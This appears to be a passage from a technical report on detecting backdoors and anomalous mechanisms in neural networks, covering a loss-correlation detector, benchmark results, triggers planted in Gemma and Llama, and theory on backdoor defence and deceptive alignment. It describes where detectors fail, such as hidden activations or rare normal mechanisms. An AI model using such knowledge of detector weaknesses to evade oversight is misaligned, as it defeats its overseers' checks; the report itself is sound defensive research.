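On the population dataset, the activation detector still reached an AUROC of 0.99 on Mistral, but AUROC can hide the problem. It compares hard Bob prompts with hard Alice prompts, and it stays high as long as Bob's prompts score higher, even if Alice's score far above anything in the trusted set. EleutherAI's plots of activations halfway through the model show normal hard prompts clearly apart from the trusted ones. An operator can set the threshold only from trusted examples, so, as with the indirect-object circuit, higher scores on new normal inputs would raise the false-alarm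 rate. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* anticipates the difficulty of choosing a threshold from easy examples when the detector must accept hard ones.

Like the partial explanation of the three-number program, the trusted set for the population task omits some normal cases, which then look anomalous. Adding small cities to the trusted set would fix the problem for this task, since anyone can look up a population. The experiments restrict the trusted set to easy questions because, when a model is more capable than its operators, people may be unable to check its answers to hard questions and so could not add them to the trusted set.

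## Comparing each input with trusted examples

The detectors in the quirky-model tests kept a model's weights fixed and recorded what happened inside it. Keenan and colleagues instead change the weights slightly, repeatedly, and record how the loss on each input changes. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, a change that damages the mechanism should raise the loss on both. For example, a change that weakens the part of an image classifier that detects wings should raise the loss on most photographs of airplanes, but not on one that the classifier labels "airplane" because of a hidden checkerboard pattern.

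### From weight changes to a score

The method needs a model whose weights can be adjusted by gradient descent and a set of trusted inputs. It uses neither a circuit nor activations:

1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take a small step that lowers the loss on a few inputs from the sampling set. Pull the weights slightly back towards their trained values and add random noise.
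3. With the changed weights, measure the loss on every reference input and every new input. Nobody knows the right answer for a new input, so measure its loss against the answer the model originally gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 one or two thousand times, which gives each input a long list of losses.
5. Calculate the correlation between the new input's list and each reference input's list, and average the correlations. A low average raises an alarm.

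The sampling procedure comes from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which uses the covariance between losses to estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour. Keenan and colleagues switched to correlation because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more, which can inflate the covariance. They also tried two variants for image classifiers. One averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, since a normal airplane image should behave like other airplane images but not like ship images. The other does the same with a measure that also penalises differences in the average loss and in how much the loss varies.

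### Sharp and flat directions

In some directions, a small change to the weights quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs. These directions are sharp, and have a high curvature. In flat directions, the same change makes almost no difference. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the model to keep working on normal inputs, so Keenan and colleagues argue that the backdoor must mostly use flat directions. Near the trained weights, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and z′ is roughly

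Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)) ≈ g(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(z′)

where ℓ(z) is the loss on z, and the gradient g(z) is how fast that loss changes as each weight changes. H is a matrix containing the curvatures of the trusted loss, and I is the identity matrix. β sets how strongly the sampling avoids weights that harm performance on trusted inputs, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the weights back. Because of the inverse, the sampled weights move a lot in flat directions and little in sharp ones.

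In this original example, a model has only two directions, with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, and β and γ are both 1. The sharp direction gets a weight of 1 ÷ 101, or 0.0099, and the flat one gets 1 ÷ 1.01, or 0.990. A clean input has the gradient (1, 0) and an anomalous input has the gradient (1, 1), so both depend equally on the sharp direction. The covariance of their losses is 0.0099. The variance is 0.0099 for the clean input and 0.0099 + 0.990 = 1 for the anomalous one. Their correlation is 0.0099 ÷ √(0.0099 × 1), or about 0.10, whereas two clean inputs would have a correlation of 1.

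The correlation depends heavily on the settings. With β at 100 and γ at 10,000, the correlation between the same two inputs is 0.58, because the strong pull towards the trained weights makes the two directions more alike. Keenan and colleagues used these settings to check the argument on a network of about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits. In theory, detection works if the square of the ratio between the clean and the anomalous correlation is above 1. This squared ratio is 101 in the first version of the example, 3 in the second and 1.15 in the digit network.

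A value of 1.15 means that clean inputs correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than backdoored inputs do. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which clean and backdoored gradients always point the same way as trusted ones. In the digit network, clean gradients usually did, but backdoored gradients did so less often, which should widen the gap. The gradients also differed as predicted, with 90% of the gradient energy (the sum of the gradient's squared components) in the 208 sharpest directions for clean inputs and in the 1,605 sharpest for backdoored inputs.

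The formula, which Keenan and colleagues offer as geometric intuition, assumes that the trusted loss curves upwards in every direction. This isn't true of real neural networks. The sampling doesn't need this assumption, but nobody has confirmed the argument about flat directions on a large model.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, was the main test. It scores a defence by

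(1 + fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images) ÷ 2

A defence scores 0.5 if it does nothing and 1 if it completely blocks an otherwise always successful attack without reducing accuracy on clean images. Keenan and colleagues counted every flagged image as a classifier failure, so false alarms lowered the score. They tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training images altered by the attacker. Their best variant averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. A detector that caught 90% of the triggered images and flagged 4% of the clean ones would score about 0.93.

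The gap is smaller on each dataset taken separately, because a different defence comes second:

| Dataset | Loss correlation, best variant overall | Best existing defence on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The steady performance has some value because an operator doesn't know in advance which defence will suit an attack. But on one attack against Tiny-ImageNet, the plain average of correlations scored 0.50, the same as no defence, while the best variant scored 0.77. The researchers also set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest score. This treats the detectors equally, but an operator without labelled attacks couldn't do it.

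When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the average fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence. Part of the drop may be due to attacks that seldom worked rather than to weaker detection, because no defence can score above 0.65 against an attack that succeeds 30% of the time.

An offline version of the method compares all the test inputs with one another as well as with trusted inputs. It averaged 0.97 at the 5% rate and 0.70 at the 0.1% rate. Like the quirky-model detectors that used test prompts, it can't catch the first anomaly as it happens.

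### Backdoors in language models

Keenan and colleagues also planted backdoors in two open language models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt that made the model reply with a fixed hostile phrase. The contextual trigger was a short biography in the prompt describing a software engineer, which produced the same reply. The table shows AUROCs.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Loss correlation |
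|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, simple | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Llama, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The detectors differ most on the contextual trigger. If scores followed bell curves, as in the earlier conversion, the loss-correlation detector would catch about 74% of these anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the Mahalanobis distance would catch about 2%. Activation-based detectors also generally weaken when a model hides its unusual activations.

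These tests are easier than the problem that motivates mechanism-based detection, because the anomalous answer is a hostile phrase that any reader would recognize as abnormal. The detector measures the loss on the model's own answer, so it may partly be responding to the unusual answer rather than to an unusual mechanism. The scores also leave out prompts on which the backdoor failed, which were 52% of the triggered prompts for the least trained Llama model. The image tests don't have the first problem, since "airplane" is an ordinary answer.

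The quirky addition models don't either, since both characters answer "True" or "False". The offline version of the detector got the perfect score on them, and the inputs clustered first by answer and then by character.

In 2022, ARC had suggested subtler tests using mechanisms that models develop without anyone planting them. For example, a language model might answer "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true because it treats the first as true, or because it treats the second as true. If the trusted examples included only the first mechanism, the detector would have to flag answers produced by the second. Keenan and colleagues didn't test cases like this.

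### What the method costs

Measuring every input's loss after every change to the weights is slow. On one Nvidia H100 GPU with 1,000 changes, checking a prompt took about 12 seconds for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Checking a million prompts a day at 26 seconds each would take about 300 GPUs running constantly. Keenan and colleagues found that 250 changes were enough on one image classifier, which would make the check much faster if the same held for language models.

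One proposal is to run a fast activation detector with a low threshold first, then check only the inputs it flags. This works only if the fast detector catches the anomaly. For the contextual trigger, under the same bell-curve assumption, a Mahalanobis detector that flagged 20% of normal prompts would flag only about 26% of the anomalies, and the slower detector would not be run on the rest.

The reference set can be small. On one backdoored classifier, 50 trusted images gave an AUROC of 0.99 with the class-based average. But the sampling also needs clean inputs, and the main experiments used at least 2,500 images or 4,096 prompts for that step.

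### Relearning the function from examples

Another way to look for tampering is to train a fresh copy of the model on its own answers to ordinary inputs, then check whether the copy gives the same answer on a suspicious one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out when this is enough. They define a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that output 0 or 1:

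1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from an agreed class.
2. A random input from the distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to say which.

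The order of the first two steps matters because an attacker who chose the trigger could find two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original. The defender could then only guess which one was the original.

Without limits on computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class's functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. A higher d means learning a function takes more examples.

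The defender wins by relearning the function many times, each time from a fresh sample of about 1 ÷ (5ε) inputs labelled by the function itself. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an input that the attacker changed. Most samples therefore contain no changed inputs, and a majority vote of the relearned functions usually gives the original answer. If the vote differs from the function's actual answer on the suspicious input, the defender raises an alarm.

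With enough votes, the method fails at most about 15dε of the time, where ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker may change. This bound follows from the proof, and the figures here are this report's own calculations. If d is 100 and the attacker may change one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the failure rate is at most 0.15%. The bound rises to 15% if the attacker may change one input in 10,000, and there is no guarantee at one in 1,000.

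The VC dimension of a neural network is roughly its number of parameters. Taken literally, the bound would require about 2.4 trillion examples for each relearned copy to achieve a 1% failure rate for an 8-billion-parameter model. Learning usually needs far fewer examples than such bounds suggest, but the method in the proof also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned quickly. They also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the change.

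An alternative in the paper's appendix is closer to the method of Keenan and colleagues. The defender draws a random function near the suspicious one and checks whether the answer changes. The more often a function disagrees with the suspicious one, the less likely the defender is to draw it. The draw has to range widely enough to remove the tampering, but not so widely that ordinary answers change too. Weight sampling also explores nearby functions, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it, because it stays close to the trained weights and tests for a correlation between losses instead of a change of answer. The attacker in the game also knows the defence, whereas none of the backdoors in those experiments was designed to evade this detector.

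The random trigger is the weakest part of the comparison with a model that behaves well in training and badly later. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* accepts that tampering would have to be rare enough for the theorem to apply, because training would otherwise remove it. But a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Relearning might also produce another model with the same flaw, since ordinary learning produced the first one.

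### Checking the route instead of relearning

For decision trees, a defender can skip the learning. A tree takes each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that, when inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to check how many questions led to the leaf.

To see why, consider a tree with 1,000 leaves and an attacker who may change at most one input in a trillion. (The figures are this report's own calculation.) Each question splits random inputs in half, so a leaf that takes 20 questions to reach receives about one input in a million. All the leaves at least that deep together receive at most 0.1% of inputs. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. To keep this group within the attacker's limit, the two leaves must be at least 40 questions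 deep in total, so at least one must be 20 or more deep. The trigger was chosen at random, so it is unlikely to reach a leaf that deep in the original tree, and the deep leaf is probably in the backdoored one. A defender who flags every input that takes 20 or more questions in the backdoored tree therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% and misses at most 0.1% of triggers.

This method uses the tree's structure but needs no description of what the tree computes and no trusted examples. Extending it to other kinds of function is harder. In formulas built from AND and OR gates, a defender might flag an input that gives some gate an unusual combination of signals. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula for which this fails. The formula differs from the original on a single input, but every gate receives each possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs. Rewriting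 the formula in an equivalent form exposes the trigger, because one part of the new version is active on almost no input except the trigger. A detector that checks a network's components one at a time could similarly miss an anomaly if the signals to each component look normal.

### Rare but normal mechanisms

Normal mechanisms can also use the flat directions that planted backdoors may have to use. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that curvature is an average over a dataset, so if a direction matters to only one example, its curvature is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. Suppose a normal mechanism has a curvature of 100 on the inputs that use it, but only one trusted input in 10,000 does. Its average curvature is 0.01, the same as that of the flat direction in the two-direction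 example. A normal input that relied on this mechanism could have the same gradient as the anomaly and the same correlation of 0.10 with ordinary trusted inputs.

To test how much the choice of data for measuring curvature matters, Bernstein and colleagues trained an image classifier on a dataset with 10% wrong labels, which it had to memorise, and then kept only the weight directions with the highest curvature. When they measured curvature on correctly labelled images alone, the classifier began to ignore the wrong labels but could still do the task. When they included the mislabelled images, this separation between memorisation and task performance weakened in a late layer and failed for the network as a whole.

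Some ordinary abilities of language models depend on flat directions. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) measured curvature in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model over about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest components of its MLP weights. The model then recited much less memorised text and kept its logical reasoning ability, but it became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. An operator whose trusted set contained mostly conversation could therefore get alarms on arithmetic and factual questions.

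Adding a few examples of the missing mechanism may not be enough. Keenan and colleagues put images containing the backdoor's trigger into the reference set to see how much contamination the detector could tolerate:

| Share of reference set with the trigger | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, class-based average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

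This is graceful degradation for a backdoor, but the detector doesn't know which reference images are harmless, so a normal mechanism that made up 5% of the reference set would probably also look anomalous most of the time. In the two-direction example, if 5% of reference inputs had the gradient (1, 1), a new input of that kind would get an average correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.96 for an ordinary clean input. Using the closest match instead of the average would raise the score to 1, but then a single backdoored reference example would let the backdoor through.

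Like the vault rule, this comparison requires the rarest normal mechanism to be more common than tampering, but here nobody has listed the mechanisms. With an explanation, an operator can at least see that a mechanism is missing from the list, or that a rare one is harmless. The relearning defence has the same gap because its guarantee limits false alarms only on average over the normal distribution. It could flag one rare kind of normal input every time and still meet the bound.

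Unusual inputs also trigger alarms, although many of them might be harmless. On CIFAR-10, an adapted version of the loss-correlation score distinguished familiar images from clearly unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

An alarm from this detector shows that the loss on an input doesn't vary with the losses on trusted inputs, but not which part of the network was responsible or what that part did. Grouping the flagged inputs by how their losses vary together helps a little. Keenan and colleagues found a separate cluster for each of two backdoors planted in a language model, and in an image classifier, backdoored, adversarial and unfamiliar images separated from clean ones in different ways. An operator could then examine one example from each cluster instead of every alarm, but would still need some account of the mechanism to decide whether a cluster is harmless. Attribution graphs provided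 such an account for a flagged arithmetic mistake, tracing it to a single multiplication feature.
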